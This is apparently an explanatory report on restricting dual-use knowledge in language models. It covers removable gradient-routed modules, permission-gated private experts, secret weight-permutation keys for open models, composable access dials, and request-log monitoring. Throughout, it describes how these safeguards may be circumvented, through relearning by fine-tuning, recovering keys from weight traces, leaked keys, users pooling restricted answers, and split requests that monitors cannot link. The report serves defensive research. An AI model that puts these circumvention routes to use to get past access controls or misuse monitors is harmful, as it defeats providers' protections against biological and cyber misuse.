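Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons that processes the text one fragment at a time. GRAM keeps this block as a general core and adds a small group of extra neurons, or module, for each dual-use subject. If h is the list of numbers that enters the block, the output is

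h_out = E₀(h) + m₁·E₁(h) + … + m_k·E_k(h)

Here E₀ is the core, E_i is the module for subject i, and the switch m_i is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off.

Every batch of training text carries a label that gives its subject. Let θ₀ stand for all the general weights, θ_i for the weights of module i, g₀ and g_i for their gradients, and η for the size of each training step. Leaving out refinements in how the step is calculated, a batch about subject i changes the weights as follows:

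θ_i ← θ_i − η · g_i

θ₀ ← θ₀ − η · b · g₀, where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

θ_j stays the same for every other module j

The core and module i both help to predict the text, but when b is 0, the general weights are frozen and only the module learns. Virology that the core doesn't already know then has to go into the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen when dual-use text arrives, but in the experiments they still learned from 30% of these batches for the children's stories (p = 0.3) and 50% in the main test on real dual-use text (p = 0.5).

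General text always updates the core. For a random share of general batches, GRAM also switches on one module and trains it along with the core. Without this step, the core works well alone but performs worse when a module is on. If GRAM does this on every general batch, the core comes to depend on the modules and performs worse when the provider removes them.

After training, the provider can delete a module or set its switch to 0 for a particular user. Ordinary software sets the switch, so a jailbreak can't turn the module back on, though someone who steals the account of a user with access can still use it.

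### Sixteen configurations from one run

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2^4 = 16 possible configurations, and k modules give 2^k. The public might get none of the modules, the virologist only virology, and a security firm only cybersecurity. Filtering would need a separate training run for each configuration, while GRAM produces all of them with the computation of one ordinary run.

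Roland and colleagues mostly tested five of the 16 combinations, those with one module on or none. They also switched on all four modules together, which never happens under the training rule above, and found that virology performance stayed the same.

A module can also be partly on. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance in its subject rose smoothly with that number, while general performance stayed flat. But a module at half strength is probably worse at all of virology, so it would not suit a middle tier of access for users such as biology students, who would need a module containing only the harmless part.

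### Children's stories with topics removed

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. In a model with 26 million weights, Roland and colleagues gave separate modules to four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. They compared this model with five models trained from scratch on filtered stories, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

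They convert each loss into a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. The ratio for a removed topic doesn't fall to zero, because a model trained without stories about aliens can still predict much of their ordinary English and common story patterns. The fair comparison is therefore with a model trained without the topic.

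| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The fine-tuning in the last column used 128 story passages per removed topic. It closed about half of the gap between removed and kept topics for both GRAM and the filtered models, and more than the whole gap for unlearning. These shares come from the table's compute ratios and may be somewhat high, because the kept topics got no extra training. They suggest that GRAM is about as hard to undo as filtering, but neither prevents someone from teaching the model a simple topic again.

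One of the test stories begins with a boy called Samuel, who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model wrote that he found a small glowing alien. With the module off, the story still made sense, but he found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The setting p controls how often the core learns from restricted text. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 1, the ratio for kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer can therefore improve the upper tier only by letting more of the restricted subject into the part of the model that everyone uses.

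Adding more topics did less harm. With 20 modules instead of four, general performance stayed at about 0.88, and the model still did clearly worse on removed topics than on kept ones, although the gap narrowed a little.

### Four dual-use subjects

The second experiment was closer to real use. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion fragments of web text, program code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million fragments (0.25% of the training text) on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code.

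With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology papers was about 0.98, so the upper tier lost almost nothing. Switching modules off removed knowledge of their subjects about as well as filtering did, averaged over the five configurations, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. In a separate run with 200 million weights, the ratio was 1.11 for text whose module was on and 0.69 for text whose module was off.

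The model mainly got worse at predicting specialist words. In a sentence about the herpes virus, removing the virology module made it much worse at predicting "latency", "expression" and "viral", but hardly affected its predictions of the ordinary words around them.

To test whether an outsider could restore a deleted subject, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 512 passages about it, going through them up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while unlearning lost most of its effect. The attack was small, using only about 1.3% as much text on the subject as the model had originally seen, and O'Brien and colleagues made a far larger one on their filtered models. Nobody has yet reported how much fine-tuning it would take to fully restore a subject after its GRAM module is deleted.

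A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, then used fine-tuning to add one adapter per subject. *Locket* does the reverse, using adapters to add refusals to a model that has every skill. The subject adapters matched GRAM in the main comparison, but performance fell when several were on at once. The researchers also note that they used little specialist text, which favours adapters because they may lack the capacity to learn from more. A provider with only a few small restricted subjects might therefore not need GRAM.

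### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the amount of training text along with model size. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. With the virology module on and the other three off, performance on general text and virology was close to that of an ordinary model of the same size. On the three removed subjects, larger models fell further behind their ordinary counterparts. The researchers think this is because small models learn mostly general features of language, which help with every subject, while large models also learn specialist material that they can't learn from other text.

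This is encouraging, but the compute ratio compares each model only with others of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Someone planning an attack cares about absolute ability, and could find a large model with its virology module deleted more useful than a small one trained on virology.

Anthropic also says that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as the models grew. But the attack used the same 512 passages at every size. These amounted to about 22% of the text the smallest model had seen on each subject, and about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the apparent gain in resistance therefore comes from the attack shrinking relative to the training text. A better test would increase the attacker's text along with the size of the model.

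The evidence is also more limited at the two largest sizes, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at each size. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did better than expected on the subject it was meant to keep. The researchers attribute this to changing how the training code combined gradients without adjusting another setting to match.

### Text without labels

GRAM requires labels that identify dual-use text, and nobody can label trillions of fragments by hand. In the main experiments, the researchers labelled text by its source, for example by taking cybersecurity papers from the relevant categories of a research archive. This method would miss a forum post that explains the same material.

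The researchers tested the effect of missing labels by removing them from half of the training text for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering then kept the unlabelled virology as general text. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it. After the researchers deleted the modules, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

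Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled text first concentrates virology skill in one module. That module then predicts unlabelled virology text fairly well, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. Shilov and colleagues found signs of this in a small model trained on English and Spanish, with some weights set aside for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights. In one run, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled fragments of Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% as many.

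Gradient routing may therefore have its clearest advantage over filtering where labels are poor. But the labels in these tests were missing at random, whereas in practice a labelling program would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as virology in an unusual language or in a long document about something else. If no text of a given kind is labelled, the module may not absorb it. Roland and colleagues list this type of labelling error among their open questions.

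### Private experts added to a finished model

GRAM has to be part of a model's training from the start. Huang and Singh instead add private weights to a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a learned router runs only the few it scores highest for each fragment of text.

The researchers froze an openly released model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and added 16 private experts to each of two late layers. They trained these on examples of tool use, which means calling outside programs correctly. Before the router picks its experts, trusted software adjusts the score z_e of each expert e:

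adjusted score = z_e + m_e, where m_e is 0 if the user may use expert e and −∞ if not

An expert with a score of −∞ can never be among the highest-scoring experts. In these two layers, approved users get only the private experts, and everyone else gets only the public ones. If the permission is missing or garbled, the software treats the user as unapproved.

Huang and Singh separate three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the private branch is absent when access is denied, meaning that none of its weights run. To check this, they attached independent counters to the private experts, and the counts matched the router's own records exactly. They also put a software gate on an ordinary adapter of the same size, and the adapter still ran 1,225 times when access was denied. This was only 0.04% of its usual activity, but it shows that a software gate doesn't prove that the weights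 behind it stay unused. A provider using GRAM would need to make the same check.

The second claim is that training changed only the private weights. The researchers confirmed that the public weights were identical before and after it.

The third is that the branch is useful. Here the results were mixed:

| Test | Cases | Correct with public experts | Correct with private experts |
|---|---|---|---|
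| Qwen3, tool use similar to the training examples | 100 | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen3, ToolFailBench, a separate tool-use test | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tool use similar to the training examples | 100 | 9% | 36% |
| Qwen3, tool use under complex constraints | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% |

The last row shows a null result. The researchers held this test back and used it only once. The private experts solved 23 cases and the public ones solved 24. No private expert ran without permission, so the gate worked, but it withheld no useful capability on these tasks. The share of the gap recovered is not meaningful here because there is no gap.

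Isolation also means something different in the two designs. Huang and Singh removed nothing from Qwen3's public weights. If the public model already has a dangerous skill, their private experts would give approved users a better version, but everyone else would keep the existing one. GRAM's general weights do learn from some dual-use text, but the comparison with filtered models gives evidence of what the lower tier lacks.

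### What deleting a module may leave behind

All of GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Better prediction usually goes along with better performance on real tasks, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether a model without its virology module could still help someone plan an experiment. Shilov and colleagues thought their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous abilities, such as WMDP.

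Commercial models are also trained further after they learn to predict text, so that they follow instructions and hold conversations. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen the separation or weaken it. In July 2026, Anthropic said that it had not applied GRAM to any production model and was not sure it ever would. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses gradient routing in larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than dual-use knowledge.

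Users could also paste in the missing knowledge, as they could with a filtered model. In an online discussion of a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one participant responded to this objection by arguing that the provider could watch for large amounts of pasted virology, and that making the model derive everything from scratch would at least force the attacker to use more computing. Watching for pasted material would again require classifiers, though a large set of virology papers may be easier to detect than a disguised question.

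The hardest problem is entanglement, meaning that a dangerous skill depends on much of the same knowledge as harmless ones. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Filtering out only texts about weapons might therefore leave enough for a model to work out the rest, while filtering out all biology would make the model useless to biologists. The researchers hope gradient routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities, but they claim only that it may make the trade-off less severe, and accept that some harm to related skills may be unavoidable.

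The Wikipedia experiment partly supports this hope. Shilov and colleagues compared their model with two others, one trained without biology and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. Their model was worse at biology than both, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the second. It had kept some chemistry and medicine while learning less biology from them.

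Hacking may be harder to separate than biology. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, networks, operating systems and cryptography, while the core learned from 2.4 billion fragments of ordinary program code. Deleting the module makes the model worse at predicting such papers, but it may leave the skill of finding flaws in code mostly intact because, as with filtering, the model can still learn much of that skill from ordinary code. A provider could then remove the skill only by making the public model worse at programming.

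## Secret keys for openly released weights

A removable module restricts access to a skill only while the provider keeps the module private. A provider that publishes its weights would have to leave out the virology module and send it separately to each approved laboratory. El Feghali and colleagues instead propose publishing all the weights and giving approved users a small secret key that changes how the model uses those weights.

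Capability gating is hardest when the weights are openly released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that people who hold the weights can easily switch off any classifier that comes with them, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard inside the model. The developer also can't take the weights back. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but it couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of its open model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million monthly downloads.

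Developers therefore tend to decide whether to release a model as a whole. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports on one company's rules for that decision. A working key would let developers publish a model they would otherwise have to hold back or weaken for everyone.

### The same numbers in a different order

El Feghali and colleagues call their design a Tiered Language Model. Its key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges two neurons, or two attention heads (the components that move information between words), from different layers of the network. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values.

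Suppose a tiny network handles one positive number at a time. A neuron in the first layer doubles the number, and a neuron in the second layer adds 3, so an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 13. If the key swaps the two neurons, 5 becomes 8 and then 16. The weights are the same, but the network now computes 2(x + 3) instead of 2x + 3. Applying the key again restores the original order. The key has to swap neurons between layers, because reordering neurons within a layer doesn't change the sum of their contributions.

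For a model with 180 million weights, the key contains 2 swaps of attention heads and 878 swaps of neurons. The key is small because it lists only positions. The researchers estimate that an efficiently encoded key would take up about 6 kilobytes for this model and less than 300 kilobytes for one with 100 billion weights.

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) introduced the idea in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, warning that a spy could smuggle a secret network out of a company inside a harmless one. They trained one image classifier on four tasks, each with its own key, and its accuracy on each task was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on that task alone. Other key schemes, such as the one in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), make the whole model unusable without the key, so there is no public tier.

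### Training both arrangements

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open model, its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer has to train the model from the start to work in both the public and the keyed arrangement.

In the first stage, both arrangements learn from the same public text. Let S be the weights that the key moves and R all the others, and let L_pub and L_key be the prediction errors of the two arrangements. Training then adjusts the weights as follows:

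S follows the gradient of L_key

R follows the gradient of ½ · L_pub + ½ · L_key

The public arrangement cannot affect S, so it can reduce its errors only by relying more on R. This prepares it for the second stage, when S changes again.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze R and train S on private data, using the keyed arrangement. The public arrangement still contains S, though in a different order, so this training could disturb it. They therefore add a penalty and minimise

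L = L_priv + β · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here L_priv is the keyed arrangement's error on the private data, p₀ is the public arrangement's predictions before this stage, and p is its predictions now. KL measures how much the two sets of predictions differ and is zero if they are identical. For example, if the public arrangement used to give two next words equal odds and now gives them 60% and 40%, KL is about 0.02. β, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, determines how much such a change counts. A higher β preserves public behaviour better but makes the private material harder to learn.

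Training both arrangements at every step doubles the computation, but training the keyed one only at every twentieth step worked nearly as well and added just 5%. The public arrangement also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality, so the total extra computation is about 11%.

### What the keyed arrangement learned

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 and 650 million weights on English web text, then trained the keyed arrangement of those weights on private data.

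| Private material | Weights | Keyed arrangement | Public arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion fragments of Spanish text | 650 million | Improved steadily at predicting Spanish | Did not improve |
| Examples of following instructions | 650 million | Win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate fell to about 15% |
| Facts about 400 invented people | 180 million | Recalled all of them | Recalled none |

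In the Spanish experiment, both arrangements remained about as good at English as before. Another AI model judged the answers to produce the win rates. These add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the two arrangements with each other. If so, it preferred the keyed arrangement's answers, but the rates don't show whether those answers were good or whether the public arrangement got worse.

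These models are very small. When given the prompt "La capital de España es", the public arrangement repeated fragments of it. The keyed arrangement continued in proper Spanish, but wrote that the capital was one of the cities in the province of Madrid.

The researchers also built a model with three keys, which added German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. The later languages did not erase the earlier ones, and performance on English hardly changed.

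### Attacks on the released weights

The researchers then tested what an outsider with all the weights but no key could recover. They used the invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. Nobody can guess that an invented doctor called Alice earns $83,472, so a correct answer must come from the weights.

In the first attack, the outsider fine-tunes the public arrangement on the biographies of half the people. The model soon recalled these 200 perfectly, but nothing about the other 200, even after 100 passes through the training material. It did no better than a model that had never seen any of the biographies, so the share of the gap recovered was zero. In much the same test, Deeb and Roger had recovered most of the facts from unlearned models. The difference may arise because an unlearned model once used the facts in its present arrangement of weights, whereas the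 public arrangement here never used them.

In the second attack, the outsider knows part of the key. The researchers applied random portions of it, from 5% upwards, drawing 100 of each size. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were applied, and then rose steeply. Someone guessing the swaps one at a time would therefore see almost no sign of progress in the model's answers.

Trying every key is hopeless. The number of ways to choose k swaps among N neurons is

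N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2^k · k!)

Even 10 swaps among 1,000 neurons allow about 2 × 10^50 different keys, and the real key has 878 swaps of neurons.

The third attack looked for traces of the key in the weights. Given the number of parts the key moves, a simple statistical test correctly identified about 54% of those parts in the model that had learned the biographies. In the model with three keys, the best such test identified about 41%.

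This could shorten a search considerably, though it doesn't reveal which parts swap with which. In the example with 10 swaps, an outsider who knew which 20 neurons were involved would have only about 655 million pairings left to try, which is easy for a computer. With 878 swaps, more than 10^2,000 pairings would remain. El Feghali and colleagues accept that a stronger attack could combine these traces with other clues, and suggest training the model in a way that makes the traces fainter.

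Other researchers can now try to reconstruct the key to McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M* and check their result, because the key is published alongside the model. The model is one of a series of released models with 20 to 650 million weights.

### Invented facts and real skills

The biographies are a good test of whether the weights leak private facts, such as a laboratory's unpublished measurements, but a poor guide to skills that an outsider could teach the model from other sources. For example, an outsider can teach it textbook virology by fine-tuning the public arrangement on published papers, without the key.

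In the Spanish experiments, El Feghali and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary model with 180 million weights on 2 billion fragments of Spanish. It became about as good at Spanish as the keyed arrangement of a Tiered Language Model trained on the same text. Training the keyed model on this text took about two and a half hours on eight powerful chips. The text is public, so the key would save an outsider little more than the cost of that training. Such training would cost much more for a leading model, and good training material on a dangerous subject is harder to find than Spanish web pages.

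The researchers also did not run a relearning test on Spanish, which would show whether the public arrangement learns Spanish faster after the private training than before it. They ran this test on the biographies and found no speedup, but a language is spread over many more weights than a list of salaries and may leave different traces.

Even a perfect key can only make the public arrangement as safe as a model that never learned the private material. Both arrangements learn from the same public text in the first stage, so a developer that wanted to restrict virology to users with the key would first have to filter it out of that text. The weights that the key moves would then have to hold everything the virologist needs. Larger keys let the keyed arrangement learn more, but they slightly worsened the first stage of training.

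Hacking ability would be harder to withhold with a secret key, as it is with filtering and removable modules. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also suggests that a capable model might use general reasoning to work out knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. The company, which publishes open models itself, considers this an open question.

A more demanding test already exists for ordinary open models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in hacking, using practice exercises. Nobody has reported a comparable attempt on a Tiered Language Model, and existing models of this kind are too small for the result to mean much.

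### A hard puzzle without a proof

El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks and offered no cryptographic proof. They say an attacker with a lot of computing power could search for the key more systematically or study the model's internal activity.

A large number of possible keys is not enough for security. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) tested image classifiers that work properly only with a key. In one version, an attacker's estimated key gave 89.3% accuracy, even though that version had more possible keys than others that resisted the attack. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a shared weakness in several published schemes for disguising weights, some of which use secret reordering. Its attacker also has the public model from which the secret one was made, so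 the result doesn't directly apply to Tiered Language Models.

One mathematical result suggests that the key may be hard to find. Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether some reordering of a network performs well on a hidden task is NP-complete, so no fast method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But a problem that is hard in its worst cases can still be easy in typical ones. The proof doesn't show how hard it is to find the key of a particular model, especially one whose training has left traces.

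*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) examines how an owner could control a model that runs on other people's machines. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, would give a stronger guarantee because its security is provable, but it typically makes the computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, which rules it out for large language models. Methods that only disguise the weights add almost no computation, but they have no such proof of security.

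### If the key leaks

If an approved user posts the key online, everyone who has downloaded the weights gets the full upper tier, and the share of the gap recovered becomes 1. A provider can cancel a stolen account within minutes, but it can't change the key in copies already on other people's machines. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open models come with "no undo button", and this also applies to the key. The developer could train a new model with a new key, but the old model would stay unlocked.

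The risk of a leak therefore accumulates over the years. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 organisations hold the key and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If each organisation's annual risk is 0.1%, the chance is still about 39%.

The key is only a few kilobytes, so it is easy to distribute but also easy to leak. All members of a tier hold the same key, so a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. Giving each organisation its own key would help identify the source, but in the design with several keys, each key needs its own 5% of the weights, so the available weights would soon run out.

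An approved user could also pass on the skill without sharing the key, by using the key to generate training examples for another model. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers.

The developer could keep the key on its own servers and let approved users use the keyed arrangement through accounts. It could then cut off a user who misbehaved, and outside researchers could still study the published weights. But a hospital that wanted to keep patient records on site could not run the full model on its own machines.

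For these reasons, a key is better suited to protecting information that loses its value with time, such as a company's plans for next year, than to protecting knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, which could do as much harm in ten years as today.

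## Whether restrictions hold when tiers and users combine

Most tests of gates cover one restriction and one user at a time, but a real service has many of both. Suppose a provider gives a virologist its model's full biology skills but no help with hacking, and gives a security tester full hacking help but restricted biology skills. A student gets neither. The provider would like to create the student's version by applying both restrictions. It also has to consider what the virologist and the tester can get by working together.

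Two restrictions on the same model may not both hold. When He et al. added a second lock of an older type to a model, it largely undid the first.

### Adding restrictions and pooling access

Vanagas and colleagues describe each user's permissions as a setting for many separate controls, which work like dials. Each dial determines how much of one part of the model runs for that user. With three dials that go up to 10, the example might look like this:

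| Setting | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Join: virologist and tester together | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Virologist (hacking restricted) | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Security tester (virology restricted) | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Meet: student (both restricted) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The meet takes the lower value of each dial, which adds up the restrictions. The join takes the higher value and represents what the two people can reach by pooling their access. For two settings c and c′ and any dial k,

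meet: (c ∧ c′)(k) = min{c(k), c′(k)}

join: (c ∨ c′)(k) = max{c(k), c′(k)}

One setting ranks below another, written c ⪯ c′, if none of its dials is higher. From most access to least, the order is

full access → join → each person's own setting → meet

The virologist and the tester cannot be ranked, because each has at least one dial set higher than the other's. A provider should check security at the join, where access is greatest, and usefulness at the meet, where access is most limited.

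### Running part of a weight matrix

The dials act on matrices, the tables of numbers that hold a model's weights. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, proposed controlling users' access this way, using a technique from *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (2025). It replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A. This product is a sum of pieces, each made from one column b of B and one row a of A. At level g, the model uses only the first g pieces:

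W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

If a matrix has ten pieces and the user's level is 6, the model skips the last four. The skipped pieces stay in memory, so the model can use all ten for the next user. Each level includes all the pieces in the level below.

An ordinary model stops working properly when parts of it are removed, so the researchers fine-tune it to work both in full and with randomly chosen levels.

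Vanagas and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They put a dial with ten levels on three matrices in each of its 28 layers, which allows 10^84 settings. They then searched for settings that restrict hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, and found one for each that turns down only four or five of the 84 dials. The dials act on weights that serve many subjects, unlike the modules behind GRAM's 16 configurations, which each learned one subject.

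A prompt can't change the dials, just as it can't change GRAM's switches. But Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompting or fine-tuning may still recover a suppressed ability. Vanagas and colleagues tested their restrictions with ordinary exam questions and don't establish how well the restrictions would withstand jailbreaks.

### Why a second restriction should not weaken the first

The argument that restrictions add up depends on an assumption called monotone elicitation, which means that turning dials down never makes the model better at a forbidden subject. If acc_D(c) is the model's accuracy on subject D at setting c, the assumption is

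if c ⪯ c′, then acc_D(c) ≤ acc_D(c′)

The meet ranks below both of the settings that it combines. Applying the assumption once to each gives

acc_D(c ∧ c′) ≤ min{acc_D(c), acc_D(c′)}

For example, if the virology restriction holds the model to 27% on virology questions, adding the hacking restriction can't raise that score above 27%.

The design of the dials doesn't guarantee the assumption. The dials limit what the model can compute, but not how well it uses what remains, and removing a part that was causing errors can improve its answers. Vanagas and colleagues turned down one dial at a time and recorded 2,016 changes in accuracy, each for one combination of dial, level and question group. Accuracy rose in 383 cases (19%), by up to 4.3 percentage points.

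The proof needs the assumption only where restrictions combine. If the assumption fails there by at most ξ points, the combined score can exceed the lower of the two separate scores by at most ξ. On the questions reserved for the final test, the largest excess was 2.4 points, and none was statistically significant. A provider could use 2.4 points as a measured tolerance, but would have to measure it again for new restrictions or a different kind of question.

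### Results on the reserved questions

The researchers split every set of questions in half before measuring anything. They used one half to search for restrictions and the other half only once, at the end, because a search through many settings will favour some that did well by luck. The chemistry restriction lowered the chemistry score by 16.0 points on the search half but only 5.3 on the other half.

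The table shows how many points each restriction removed on the reserved half. The last row gives the difference between the full model's score and the score expected from guessing.

| Restriction | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking | Related college subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Hacking | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Biology and hacking | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
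| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Most that could be removed | 40.1 | 22.8 | 16.6 | |

Applying the biology and hacking restrictions together worked slightly better against both subjects than either did alone. But it removed only about 12% of the model's biology score above guessing and 11% of its hacking score, so the student would still have most of both skills. Vanagas and colleagues call this result "security composes", which here means only that adding a restriction tended not to weaken the others. The restrictions also weren't very selective, since the hacking restriction reduced biology and chemistry scores while the hacking score rose slightly.

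Qwen3 answered only 43.2% of the hacking questions correctly to begin with, so its score had little room to fall. When the researchers compared only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, the dials affected hacking about as much as biology, though less than chemistry. The weak overall effect on hacking therefore doesn't prove that this skill is unusually hard to separate.

In 35 of 180 comparisons, a combination of restrictions was weaker than one of the restrictions in it. The researchers then repeated the work on another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and ran 36 statistical tests of whether combining restrictions changed their effect. Chance alone would produce about two positive results in 36 tests at the usual 5% level. The one effect that remained after correcting for this was that applying all three restrictions lowered the biology score by 6.92 points more than applying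 the biology restriction alone.

That is encouraging, but it is a single effect in SmolLM2, where some restrictions failed when applied alone. For example, the chemistry restriction raised the model's chemistry score by about 4 points on the reserved questions.

### Harmless restrictions that do damage together

Combining restrictions reduced the model's usefulness more than applying them one at a time. In SmolLM2, all three restrictions together lowered the combined score in philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics by 17.1 points, while no single restriction lowered it by more than 1.6.

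This can happen even if the effects of the restrictions simply add up. A model picks the right answer when it scores that answer higher than the alternatives. Suppose the right answer to a history question leads by 1.0, and each of two restrictions reduces that lead by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves a lead of 0.4, so the model still answers correctly, but both together bring it to −0.2, and the model answers wrongly. If every question were like this one, each restriction would appear harmless when tested alone, but the two together would reduce the model's accuracy to zero.

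Vanagas and colleagues use this example to prove that no formula based only on the damage from each restriction separately can put a useful limit on their combined damage. They also found real cases in Qwen3, which answered 92 questions in related subjects correctly under the biology and chemistry restrictions separately but got three of them wrong when both applied at once.

A provider therefore has to test each combination it plans to sell. The researchers allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to rise by at most 10%. In 24 runs on Qwen3, no combination of separately chosen restrictions stayed within this limit. Searching for a combined restriction from the start produced some that did, but then the provider can't simply build the student's version from existing parts.

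GRAM's modules seem easier to combine, since Roland and colleagues could switch on all four without hurting virology performance.

### People who share answers

The virologist can ask the model about viruses and pass the answers to the tester, who can pass back answers about hacking. Together they do at least as well in each subject as the better of the two, and no setting inside the model can prevent this. At best, a provider can withhold from a group only the subjects that none of its members may use.

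Even this can fail if the provider withholds the same subject in different ways. Suppose two users are both barred from virology, but the provider has turned down dial 1 for one of them and dial 2 for the other. Their join has both dials at full. In the Qwen3 test, the restrictions mostly used different dials, and three of the four joins were identical to full access. A common ceiling p for everyone barred from virology would avoid the problem, because

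if c ⪯ p and c′ ⪯ p, then c ∨ c′ ⪯ p

But people can still combine the answers they get, even when the dials are limited. The proof by Vanagas and colleagues shows only that a group does at least as well as its best member. A group might do better by combining partial answers or by using a second, less restricted model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that two models together succeeded at 43% of harmful coding tasks, although neither managed more than about 3% alone. Those models are old, but the result shows that testing each model separately can miss risks that arise when they are used together.

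### What logs can add

A gate that judges one request at a time can't detect this kind of misuse if each request might also come from an honest user. Keeping a record of each user's requests helps. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared a monitor that judged single requests with one that kept each user's most suspicious requests and judged them together. Each monitor's score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, judging requests together raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the task, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

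This assumes the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one user. Even then, Brown and colleagues found that people who expected the monitoring could greatly increase its false positives.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now want to look for patterns across requests. Anthropic already retains data for this purpose, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system that lets business customers keep the records in their own storage. Automated checks scan those records for patterns and send warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI sees a warning's category and severity but not the conversation. Neither announcement explains whether these checks can connect the activity of separate customers.

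### What logs cannot add

Imagine that three strangers each ask a model an ordinary question. Now imagine that the three accounts belong to one person, who will combine the answers to do harm. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, so are the logs. Any rule that the provider applies to them will make the same decisions in both. By Bayes' rule,

P(pooled | log) / P(separate | log) = P(pooled) / P(separate)

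The provider is exactly as uncertain after reading the log as before. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Studying the model's answers or internal activity doesn't help either, because both depend on the same requests and carry no information about who will share the answers later.

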